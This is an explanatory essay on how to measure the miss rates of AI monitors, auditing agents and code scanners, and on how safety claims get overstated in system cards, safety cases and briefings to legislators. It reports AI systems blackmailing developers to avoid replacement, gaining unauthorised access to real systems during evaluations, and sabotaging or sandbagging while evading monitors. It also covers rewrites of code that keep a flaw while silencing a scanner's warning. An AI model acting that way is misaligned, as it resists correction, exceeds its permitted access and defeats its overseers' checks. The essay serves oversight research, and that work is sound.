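The company could truthfully say that its monitor caught everything employees reported and 35 other problems. The monitor would still have missed 45 of the 100 problems, and those 45 would appear in neither set of records. The comparison would give the right miss rate only if the problems employees noticed were no easier for the monitor to detect than the rest. That seems unlikely, because employees and the monitor would both notice a deleted folder but might both miss a slightly altered experiment.

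Even for conspicuous problems, if 20 were reported and the monitor had flagged all of them, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below about 14%. If it had flagged all of 300 reported problems, the limit would be about 1%.

One of OpenAI's monitoring researchers has replied to a similar objection, that employee reports are an easy test for a monitor compared with an agent that is trying to avoid detection. He argued that such an agent would first have to think of a way to avoid it, and that the monitor should catch this planning because current models reveal so much in their written reasoning. This argument is reasonable for plans that a model needs to work out in words, but weaker for harm that needs no plan, such as a careless mistake that neither the agent nor the monitor recognises as a mistake.

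OpenAI also runs several monitors on each record, including older models. If two monitors each miss 20% of harmful runs and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 4%. If they miss the same runs, together they still miss 20%. Models from one company may well make similar mistakes, since the company may have trained them on similar data, so the benefit of a second monitor needs to be measured.

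### Eight real flags among a thousand

Harmful runs are usually rare, which limits what users can learn from a monitor's flags. In another invented example, agents complete one million runs, ten of which are harmful. The monitor reviews every run, misses 20% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 1,000 | 1,008 |
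| Not flagged | 2 | 998,990 | 998,992 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Only one flag in 126 is correct, even though the monitor correctly clears 99.9% of harmless runs. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, checking them all takes 168 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, to find eight harmful runs. Reviewers who have dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one. If they dismiss two of the eight, the company learns about six of the ten harmful runs.

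A developer can reduce reviewers' workload by making the monitor less sensitive. Suppose a new setting cuts the false alarm rate to 0.01% but raises the miss rate to 50%. Reviewers would then have about 105 flags to check, and five of them would be real. A larger share of the flags would be correct, but the monitor would miss five harmful runs instead of two.

Misuse classifiers, which screen users' requests and a model's replies for content such as help with weapons, involve the same trade-off. They often block a request immediately instead of sending it to a reviewer. On a service with 100 million harmless requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 false alarms a day. Blocking those requests would annoy users, so the developer has a commercial reason to tolerate more misses. A miss rate is therefore little help in judging a classifier without the matching false-alarm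 rate.

The figure for unflagged runs can also mislead. In the example, 99.9998% of the runs that the monitor didn't flag are harmless, but this is mainly because harmful runs are rare. Of all the runs, flagged or not, 99.999% are harmless. The absence of a flag makes a particular run about five times less likely to be harmful.

In March, OpenAI said it had not yet detected any real examples of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The strength of this evidence depends on the miss rate for those behaviours and on how many cases there might have been. A monitor that misses one case in five would miss all of ten unrelated cases only about once in ten million times. But if the ten were versions of the same trick, a monitor that missed one would probably miss the others, and the chance of missing all ten would be much closer to one in five.

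### Miss rates and the data behind them

Companies' reports often give figures that readers could mistake for miss rates. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring caught attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions. This figure excludes any attempts the monitor missed. If it missed half of all attempts, the true rate would be twice the reported one.

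METR reviewed the monitoring of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises that work, says that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. This is better evidence that monitors can catch real problems than a laboratory test would be. But calculating a miss rate would also require an estimate of how many instances the monitors missed.

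To measure misses directly, a developer needs cases it already knows are harmful. OpenAI and Anthropic use synthetic cases, which are records of agent activity constructed to contain harmful actions. OpenAI also lists audits of current traffic and tests on recorded incidents. Recorded incidents are real, but someone or something had to detect them, so they have the same bias as employee reports. Audits can reveal unnoticed problems, but at the rates in the invented example, an auditor would have to read about 500,000 randomly chosen unflagged runs to expect to find one miss.

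The choice of synthetic test cases can greatly change a monitor's measured miss rate. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study from November, found miss rates of up to 23% for one monitor that OpenAI used to run, depending on how the test cases were produced. The lowest rate was 0.2%, according to *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

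Out of 1,000 harmful runs, that monitor would miss two at the lower rate and 230 at the higher one. If harmful runs were spread evenly, raising coverage from 99.2% to 99.9% would let the monitor check at most seven more of them. So for a company that already reviews nearly all of its agents' activity, uncertainty about the miss rate can matter far more than the last fraction of a percent of coverage.

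Neither 0.2% nor 23% is an estimate of what the monitor missed in real use. Griffin and colleagues argue that anyone who treats a measured miss rate as evidence about real use must separately justify why the test cases are informative about real use. They consider how to do this convincingly an open problem. A developer might say that its test cases are harder to detect than real ones, which would make the measured rate a cautious estimate, but the developer would have to justify that claim too.

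A miss rate can also become outdated as the monitored models change. Earlier in 2026, METR found that the most advanced models still relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. By December 2, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) had reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening in AISI's pre-release tests. A monitor that reviews the same share of activity as it did last year may therefore catch less of the harm in that activity.

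## How can a tool's miss rate be measured?

Nobody has a list of the problems a tool has missed, so testers have to measure its miss rate indirectly. They can plant problems and count how many the tool finds, or alter a case in a way that shouldn't matter and see whether the tool's verdict changes. They can also use the overlap between two tools' findings to estimate how many problems both missed.

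### Twenty-nine planted flaws

A positive control is a case known to contain the problem, which testers use to check whether a tool can find it. One control can expose a completely broken tool, such as a harness whose prompts never reach the model. Measuring a miss rate takes more controls, and engineers who inspect aircraft and spacecraft for cracks worked out decades ago how many are needed.

NASA wants inspections of critical metal parts on crewed spacecraft to find at least 90% of flaws of a given size, with 95% confidence. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes one accepted test, which uses at least 29 specimens with flaws of that size. The inspector passes by finding all 29.

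The number 29 comes from the same reasoning as the rule of three. An inspector who finds 90% of such flaws has a 0.9^n chance of finding n in a row. That chance is 5.2% for 28 flaws and 4.7% for 29, so 29 is the smallest number that brings it below 5%. An inspector who finds fewer than 90% is even less likely to pass. Demonstrating 95% detection takes 59 flaws without a miss, and 99% takes 299.

Many good inspectors also fail the test. Someone who finds 95% of flaws has only a 23% chance of finding 29 in a row. *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution*, an explainer from the standards organisation ASTM, describes a second chance, in which an inspector who misses one flaw may try 17 more and pass with 45 out of 46. That score would be strong enough evidence if the test had been set at 46 flaws from the start. But an inspector who finds exactly 90% of flaws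 has a 7.2% chance of passing on either the first or the second attempt, so the confidence is about 93%. AI developers who add test cases after a disappointing result weaken their evidence in the same way, unless their calculation allows for the extra attempt.

ASTM stresses that the trials must be independent and the flaws of the same type and size. Testing an AI monitor on 29 planted cases of data theft therefore provides no evidence about whether it would notice a sabotaged experiment. If the 29 cases are rewordings of a single theft, the test provides little evidence even about other thefts.

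A tool could also pass by flagging everything. NASA's tests therefore include places with no flaw, and the target in the guidebook's examples is a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, again with 95% confidence. An AI tool that gives only yes-or-no verdicts would have to judge 299 harmless cases without a false alarm to support the same claim.

Koshti and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer cases, and recommend at least ten flawed specimens and 40 measurements of unflawed metal. The method uses the strength of each signal instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and assumes that the strengths follow a bell curve. It could also measure the miss rate of a monitor that gives each run a suspicion score. However, the method is invalid if many signals reach the top of the scale, and a monitor that scores from 0 to 100 may well give most obvious cases 100.

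A single detection rate is also a poor description of a tool that finds large flaws and misses small ones. Engineers test an inspection method on 40 to 60 flaws of different sizes and plot the probability of detection against flaw size. They use the curve to find the smallest flaw that the method detects at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* points out that about one in ten flaws of this size may still escape. Medical laboratories use a similar concept, the limit of detection, which a guideline quoted in *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool* defines as the lowest concentration that a test can consistently detect. Laboratories first measure blank samples, because a test can give a small reading even when the substance is absent. For an AI tool, "size" could be how often a model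 misbehaves, or how much of a long run is harmful. A toolmaker could then say which problems are too small for its tool to find reliably.

### Hidden behaviours planted in AI models

Researchers have planted flaws in whole AI models to test the people and tools that audit them. In a game that Anthropic ran in 2025, four human teams audited a model that had learned to secretly pursue high scores from its training process instead of what its developers wanted. Three teams found the hidden objective. If each team counts as one trial, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The game is also hard to repeat because auditors who know the answer can't play again.

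Researchers can run AI auditors as many times as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI investigator solved the same game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and running many copies and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had used the game to develop the investigator as well as to test it, so the investigator may do worse on other models. Another agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to review.

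Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or loyalty to a particular country. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The combinations made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

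An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if another AI model judged any of the ten guesses to be right. The investigator audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, for 896 audits per set.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| A helper that writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
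| A helper that gets the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-team tool | 30.9% |
| A method that pushes the model's internal activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Even with the best tool and ten guesses per audit, the investigator failed to find the answer in 42% of audits. The miss rate depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviours. It was about 15% for models trained on documents, which, given the overall rate, implies about 69% for models trained on conversations, although the 14 behaviours were the same. This difference makes sense because the tool asks a model to continue raw text, and documents are raw text.

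Tools also differed in which behaviours they helped to find. With chat alone, the investigator found a planted behaviour about animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, and excessive deference to users in 17. With Petri's summaries, it found the animal welfare behaviour in 37 and the deference in 41. The summaries slightly lowered the overall detection rate but more than doubled the detection of deference, which a company that looked only at overall rates would miss.

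Some of the misses came from the investigator, which never used the plain text-continuation tool in two thirds of the audits that offered it. The measured miss rate therefore depends on both the tool and its user, and a newer model than Haiku 4.5 might get more out of the same tools. AuditBench contains no clean models, so it can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless one.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly. Without him, the automated audit exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

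Petri had in fact produced clear evidence against the other two, and its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged that evidence. The evidence was lost when the tool combined thousands of conversations into one report and a set of average scores. Of the four steps that take a problem to the reader, the tool managed to flag the sabotage but failed to report it. A test that measured only recall on single conversations would not have revealed this fault.

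Three saboteurs is still a small sample. By the same reasoning as for the 29 flaws, finding all three supports a detection rate of at least 37%, with 95% confidence. The researcher also knew he was looking for sabotage, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide it. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge this last limit in their title, where they claim success only against an "overt" saboteur.

Testing models with planted behaviours can also provide the success rate against unsafe models that Kaur's formula for adaptive red-teaming requires. But the formula's result is reliable only to the extent that these models resemble really unsafe ones.

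### Notches and cracks

Aircraft engineers have measured how much that resemblance matters. Cutting a notch in metal is easier than growing a crack, so test specimens often contain notches. *NDT Comparison of In-service Cracks, Manufactured Cracks and EDM Notches* (Piotrowski and Bode, 2006) compares the signals from notches with those from natural cracks, including cracks in a retired Boeing 727. All four methods tested use electric currents induced in the metal.

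| Inspection method | Natural crack with the same signal as a 0.1-inch notch |
|---|---|
| Medium-frequency pencil probe | 0.110 inches |
| Low-frequency sliding probe | 0.225 inches |
| Low-frequency rotating probe | 0.240 inches |
| Remote-field probe | 0.080 inches |

An inspector who passed a test on 0.1-inch notches with the sliding probe might miss real cracks twice as long. With the remote-field probe, the notches were slightly harder to detect than the cracks, which in this case came from reassembled parts. So a tester can't apply one correction to every tool. Signals from natural cracks also varied much more than signals from notches, so even with a correction that was right on average, some cracks would be harder to find than expected.

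Planted behaviours in AI models can also make a tool's miss rate look too low or too high. Training a model for one narrow behaviour may leave an obvious trace in its internal activations, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this could make their models easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely. The training can also damage a model in ways that make the behaviour harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules for decisions such as when to buy a car. The models had lost about 14% of their score on a test of conversation, and their written reasoning differed clearly from the original model's.

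Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method, which restored much of what they had lost. They then tried to recover the rules with the logit lens, a technique that translates a model's internal activations into words. The technique improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models, it also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). These are correlations in small models, and most of the nine tools tested on the first set showed no clear link. Still, anyone who tested the logit lens only on the damaged models would probably have underrated it.

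A miss rate measured on planted cases can therefore be higher or lower than the rate on natural ones. NASA requires planted flaws to produce signals no stronger than those from natural flaws, so that any error overstates the miss rate. Engineers need natural cracks to check this. AI developers have few confirmed examples of real misbehaviour, and most of those were relatively easy to notice. Until they have more, they can at least plant each problem in several ways and publish a separate miss rate for each. For the monitor whose measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%, a single average would have hidden that variation.

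### Changing a case without changing its meaning

Evron suggests a way to test code scanners without knowing where the flaws are. The tester makes a change that doesn't affect what the code does, such as renaming a file, moving it to another folder or adding a comment, and then checks that the scanner's findings stay the same.

If two versions of a program behave identically, either both contain a flaw or neither does. A scanner that flags one version and clears the other is therefore wrong about exactly one of them, and the tester can count that error without knowing which verdict is wrong. When the verdicts match, the scanner is wrong about both versions or neither, so counting disagreements gives only a minimum error rate. If a share f of the pairs get different verdicts, the error rate across all versions is at least f/2. With 1,000 pairs and 60 disagreements, at least 60 of the 2,000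 verdicts, or 3%, are wrong.

The true rate could be much higher, because a scanner that misses a flaw in both versions passes the test. The errors may also be false alarms. To count only misses, the tester has to start from cases known to contain the problem.

The same test works for a scorer or a monitor. A scorer should still mark a harmful reply as harmful if someone puts it in a numbered list, and a monitor should still flag an agent's theft of a file if the file has a different name. A developer could have found the fault in the scorer that recognised "THREAT_TYPE" but not "Threat Type" by changing only the capital letters and the underscore.

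Researchers have used this approach for years on static analysers, which look for flaws in source code without running it. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024) reports 12 misses and two false alarms in three widely used analysers. An older method compares the verdicts of two analysers with similar rules, but it can't reveal a mistake that both make. Comparing an analyser with itself avoids that problem.

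Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing*, had a language model write the altered programs and found 66 faults in six analysers. Developers have confirmed or fixed 32 of them. Some of the tests change a program's meaning on purpose. If the model repairs a flaw, the warning should disappear, and if it inserts one, a warning should appear. In one case, an analyser kept warning about a flaw after the repair. These tests reveal errors that harmless changes can't, but testers have to confirm that the repair or the new flaw is real.

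Even changes that are supposed to preserve meaning need to be checked. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) examined 39 such changes from published software, and only 16 came through a manual check with no errors found. If a change accidentally removes the flaw, a tester who trusts the change will count the tool's correct verdict as a miss.

The result also depends on how the changes are made. Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, started with 172 real flaws that CodeQL, a popular analyser, had detected. They showed a language model each warning and asked for three ordinary-looking rewrites that kept the flaw. At least one rewrite silenced the warning for 26.2% of the flaws, and manual checks confirmed that those flaws were still there. When the same model tidied up the code without seeing the warning, CodeQL still detected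 every flaw.

The first figure is based on three attempts per flaw. Of the 514 individual rewrites, 70 (13.6%) silenced the warning. Neither figure is CodeQL's miss rate on ordinary code, because the researchers started with flaws it had already found and asked for rewrites that might keep it from finding them again. The experiment does show that the disappearance of a warning is weak evidence that the flaw was fixed. Developers who ask an AI assistant to keep editing until the warning goes away may get a clean report while the original flaw remains.

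### Counting what two tools both missed

Suppose tool A finds 40 problems in a company's records, tool B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Together, the tools have found 50 different problems. Tool A found 20 of tool B's 30, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the problems, its 40 findings are two thirds of 60, so there are 60 problems and ten that neither tool found. The general formula is

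estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

By this estimate, tool A misses 33% of problems and tool B misses 50%. Ecologists call the method capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

This method works on real problems, so nobody has to plant any. But someone has to check the findings. If ten of tool A's 40 findings were false alarms that tool B didn't share, the estimate should have been 30 × 30 / 20 = 45 instead of 60. The estimate is also imprecise when the numbers are small. In the original example, its standard error is about five, so the number of unseen problems could easily be anywhere from almost none to 20.

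The biggest weakness is the assumption that the tools work independently. On average, the estimate comes out at roughly

true total × P(A finds it) × P(B finds it) / P(both find it)

If the tools are independent, the probability that both find a problem is the product of their separate probabilities of finding it, and the estimate is about right. If both tools find the same easy problems and miss the same hard ones, they overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the denominator too large and the estimate too low.

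This can go badly wrong, as the earlier example of employees and a monitor shows. The monitor correctly flagged 55 problems, including all 20 that employees had reported, so the formula gives a total of 20 × 55 / 20 = 55. The monitor appears to have found every problem, although there were actually 100.

Real tools sometimes miss the same flaws. Cao and colleagues took the rewrites that had stopped CodeQL from reporting a flaw and ran them through two other analysers, built by different developers using different methods. Of the rewrites that all three tools could in principle handle, 53% evaded all three. We can't tell how far this overlap exceeds chance without knowing how often the other two tools miss flaws in general. But shared rules can cause shared misses, as when four of Evron's scanners skipped the same file because its name had no extension.

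Tools that specialise in different problems cause the opposite error. If one monitor mainly catches data theft and another mainly catches sabotage, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will greatly overestimate the number of unseen problems. A company that runs two monitors built on similar models should worry more about shared blind spots and treat the estimate as a probable minimum.

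### Choosing a method

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cases | A miss rate, with a confidence limit, for one kind of problem | A difference between planted problems and real ones |
| Altered cases | A minimum error rate on the pairs tested | Problems that the tool misses in every version |
| Overlapping tools | A rough estimate of the unseen problems in real data | Problems that none of the tools can find |

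Only planted cases can support a claim about a tool's miss rate, such as "this monitor catches at least 90% of cases like these". Altered cases take less work to make and are most useful for finding faults to fix. If two tools find few of the same problems, many others may remain undetected, but a large overlap is only weak evidence that few remain.

A good result can also go out of date. According to Koshti and colleagues, inspectors perform worse in the field than in the demonstration test, partly because no test can include every condition they will meet. NASA's guidebook therefore recommends that inspectors keep measuring metal blocks with known flaws during ordinary work. An AI company could likewise mix planted harmful runs into its monitor's daily traffic without telling the human reviewers which ones they are. If the monitor used to catch 29 out of 29 and now catches 20, something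 in the system has broken, and the company can find out before a real case is missed. It would have to keep planting new runs made with its latest models, because old recordings would test the monitor only on how last year's agents behaved.

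## How do overstated claims reach safety cases and policy?

A developer that has measured how often its tools miss problems must also report that figure to people who will never run the tools. The figure reaches them through several documents, and each writer shortens the previous version. The wording in this table is invented, but real results reach readers in much the same way.

| Document | Wording | What the writer left out |
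|---|---|---|
| Tool's log | 520 prompts sent, 20 timeouts, 500 replies scored, none flagged | |
| Tool's summary | No harmful output in 520 prompts | The timeouts |
| System card | The model produced no harmful output in red-team testing | The number of prompts, the language, and the fact that each prompt got one reply |
| Safety case | The model refuses harmful requests | The scorer's miss rate and the difference between test prompts and real use |
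| Threshold decision | The model is below our threshold for dangerous misuse | The chance that the safety case is wrong |
| Briefing for legislators | The developer tested the model and found it safe | Which harms the developer tested for |

A claim can become overstated without anyone in this chain lying. The programmer who designed the summary counted prompts because that was the number the user had entered. The system card's writer had dozens of tests to describe, and the safety case's writer wanted a premise about the model rather than about 500 English prompts. The person deciding about the threshold has to answer yes or no, and the person writing the briefing has probably never seen the log.

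The last row leaves out much of what the test showed. Five hundred clean replies put an upper limit of 0.6% on the rate of flagged harm, or 0.75% on the rate of harm itself if the scorer catches 80% of harmful replies. If all 20 timeouts had hidden harmful replies, the harm rate in the test would have been 3.8%. A legislator can't work out any of these figures from "found it safe".

Careful wording in later documents can't repair the loss either. Kaur cites the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that relabelling, aggregating or reformatting a result can't add to the evidence in it. If a system card expresses more confidence than the test supports, the extra confidence needs other evidence, which the card should identify.

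### What system cards leave out

In a preliminary check, Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by leading AI developers. They gave exact counts of both the harmful cases and the cases tested for only one endpoint (a single measured outcome). None of the nine gave enough information to judge how far the cases depended on one another. The one endpoint presumably comes from the Claude 2 model card, which is among the nine, but as we saw, we can't work out the harm rate per response from its counts.

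Omitting the denominator is not an overstatement, since the developer may have run a very large test and not reported its size. But readers who can't tell a large test from a small one have to discount both equally, so developers gain much less from running a large one.

Other reviews have found similar gaps. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard called STREAM, and recommends more openness where reporting is still limited. These gaps in reporting do not show that the developers' conclusions were wrong.

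Missing reasoning is more serious. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish results from tests of dangerous capabilities and conclude that their models are not too dangerous. Stein-Perlman (2025) argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that the companies usually didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion. This was especially true of biological weapons and hacking, where the models often appeared to do well at the dangerous tasks.

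A strong result on such a test needs more explanation than a weak one. The company may have a good explanation, for example that the test consists of short questions while a real attack would take months of laboratory work. But outsiders can't assess the explanation unless the company gives it. Some details of biological tests could help an attacker, which is a reason to withhold the questions but seldom the whole argument.

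Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies underestimated their models' abilities because they didn't try hard enough to bring them out. If he is right, the reports overstated safety, whereas a missing explanation only leaves a claim unsupported. His criticism of the missing explanations is easier to check, because anyone can look for the reasoning in a published report. He said the companies shared too little for outsiders to tell how bad the underestimates were.

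In the comments, a reader complained that the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had only a few lines about tests in which Claude blackmailed developers who tried to replace it. That complaint is about a model's tendencies, while Stein-Perlman was writing about capabilities. He closed by asking companies only to report their results and explain how they interpret them, and he accepted that better testing and real accountability would take more resources.

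His analysis dates from June 2025, and at least one of the three companies now publishes much more of its reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims, two of which are divided into smaller claims. This lets readers dispute a particular step, which is hard to do when a company only asserts that a model is safe.

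### Two safeguards in one argument

Safety cases often rely on several safeguards at once, and small overstatements about each of them can combine into a large one. In this invented example, users make 1,000 harmful attempts, and each attempt must get past two safeguards, a filter on requests and a monitor that reads what the model does. The safety case claims that each misses 1% of harmful attempts. If the misses are unrelated, the number that get past both is

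1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1

or one attempt in 10,000. Now suppose that each safeguard really misses 20%.

| True miss rate of each safeguard | Get through if misses are unrelated | Get through if both miss the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 20% | 40 | 200 |

The author of the safety case understated each miss rate by a factor of 20, but the multiplication turns this into a factor of 400. If the two safeguards also miss the same cases, the second one adds nothing, and 200 attempts get through, 2,000 times as many as the safety case claims. Partial overlap falls in between. If both safeguards have a miss rate of m, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that gets past both is

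m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With a miss rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.5, that is 12%, or 120 attempts.

An honest test can produce an error of this size. The measured miss rate of one former OpenAI monitor ranged from 0.2% to 23%, depending on how the testers produced their cases. Confusing coverage with the miss rate can also produce an error this large. Suppose both safeguards really do miss only 1% of what they examine, but both depend on a shared log that never receives 200 of the 1,000 attempts. Of the 800 that arrive, about 0.08 get through. The other 200 all get through because neither safeguard sees them. The safety case would state both miss rates correctly but underestimate the number of attempts that get through by a factor of about 2,000.

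Real safeguards develop gaps that their owners don't notice. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report for a cybersecurity audience, describes the company's disclosure of a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months. Anthropic then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, although the new rating was still no higher than "low". The earlier assessment is a documented overstatement, since the company itself withdrew it for a less favourable one. The correction followed the same route as the original claim, from a fault in a safeguard to a revised rating in a public report.

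Evidence in a safety case combines in a similar way to safeguards. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to exist undetected in the company's models, which is stronger than any of the four narrower claims that support it. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment both suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. Evidence from deliberately adversarial training and from the models' actual training processes suggests only that it is "somewhat unlikely".

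That can be sound. If each of four independent pieces of evidence divided the odds of misalignment by three (an invented figure), together they would divide the odds by 81. But if all four depended on the models not recognising tests, they could fail together, and the combined evidence might divide the odds by little more than three. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes. Readers can check the step from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" by asking how many of the four pieces of evidence that limitation would weaken.

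Kaur suggests a way to detect when a safety case combines evidence overconfidently. If every source of evidence had a calculated maximum weight, a safety case that expressed more confidence than those maximums allowed in total would be unsound. She has not worked this out formally, and she isn't confident that it would work on real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative judgements.

### Has the model crossed a threshold?

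Developers' safety policies set thresholds that usually require stronger precautions once a model reaches them. Applying a threshold reduces an uncertain estimate to a yes or a no, so someone who is only 55% sure that a model is below the threshold can write "not crossed", just like someone who is 95% sure. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's judgements of this kind, and its reviews are the best public evidence of how well such conclusions withstand scrutiny.

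The first concerned Anthropic's February 2026 report, in which the company argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse answer options. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

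METR also found that Anthropic, in summarising the survey, had mistakenly counted one missing response as negative. This is the same kind of error as a test harness recording an empty reply as a refusal, but a person made it, in a document meant for the board and the public. One miscounted answer matters more in a small survey, and the survey's small size was one of METR's complaints.

If METR had judged from the report alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. So a safety claim can be true even if the document that contains it doesn't establish it. The later evidence is some reassurance about this model, but the next claim with equally weak support may be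 false.

METR published two reviews of the August 2026 report, with very different access for each. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and its comments did not change any of the reviewers' conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) sums up the verdict in a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

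Reviewers in that position can check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence the company describes, but they can't easily check whether the description is accurate. If they had seen only a summary of the February survey, with the missing response already counted as a "no", they would have had nothing to compare it with.

The November review examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data, including measurements from training, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to METR's list as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress compared with before AI assistance. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work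 was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models that existed on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The wider study behind the review estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

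The interval from 1.3 to 3 contains the threshold, so neither "crossed" nor "not crossed" describes it well. The definition of the threshold adds doubt. If AI caused 60% of the increase, for instance, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to only about 1.6 times the earlier rate. But METR's comparison period already included AI assistance, so a comparison with the time before AI assistance would give a higher figure. METR's "plausible" fits this evidence. Anthropic's August statement looks too confident beside it, but the dispute is about judgement, and METR did not find a false number like the one in February.

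METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had now met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

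In all three reviews, METR, an outside body with good access, agreed that the risk was low but objected to the evidence, the method or the threshold decision. This matters in judging how dangerous overstatement has been so far, because developers have grounds for confidence beyond the results they publish. The reviews also show how qualifications can return to a document. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the February report after its comments, and METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6 covers both the February 11 version and a revised version of March 3.

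Anthropic also volunteers some qualifications. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of these reports but credits the August one with revealing alarming information that the company didn't have to disclose, provided it isn't silently omitting the worst. Some summaries keep the doubts too. Benzinga, writing for investors, mentioned the growing uncertainty about autonomous AI in its opening sentence.

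### What reaches legislators and regulators

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

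"We found three incidents" was true in July, but anyone who repeated it as "there were three incidents" was wrong. Only a reader who knows how the company selected the transcripts would hesitate to make that change.

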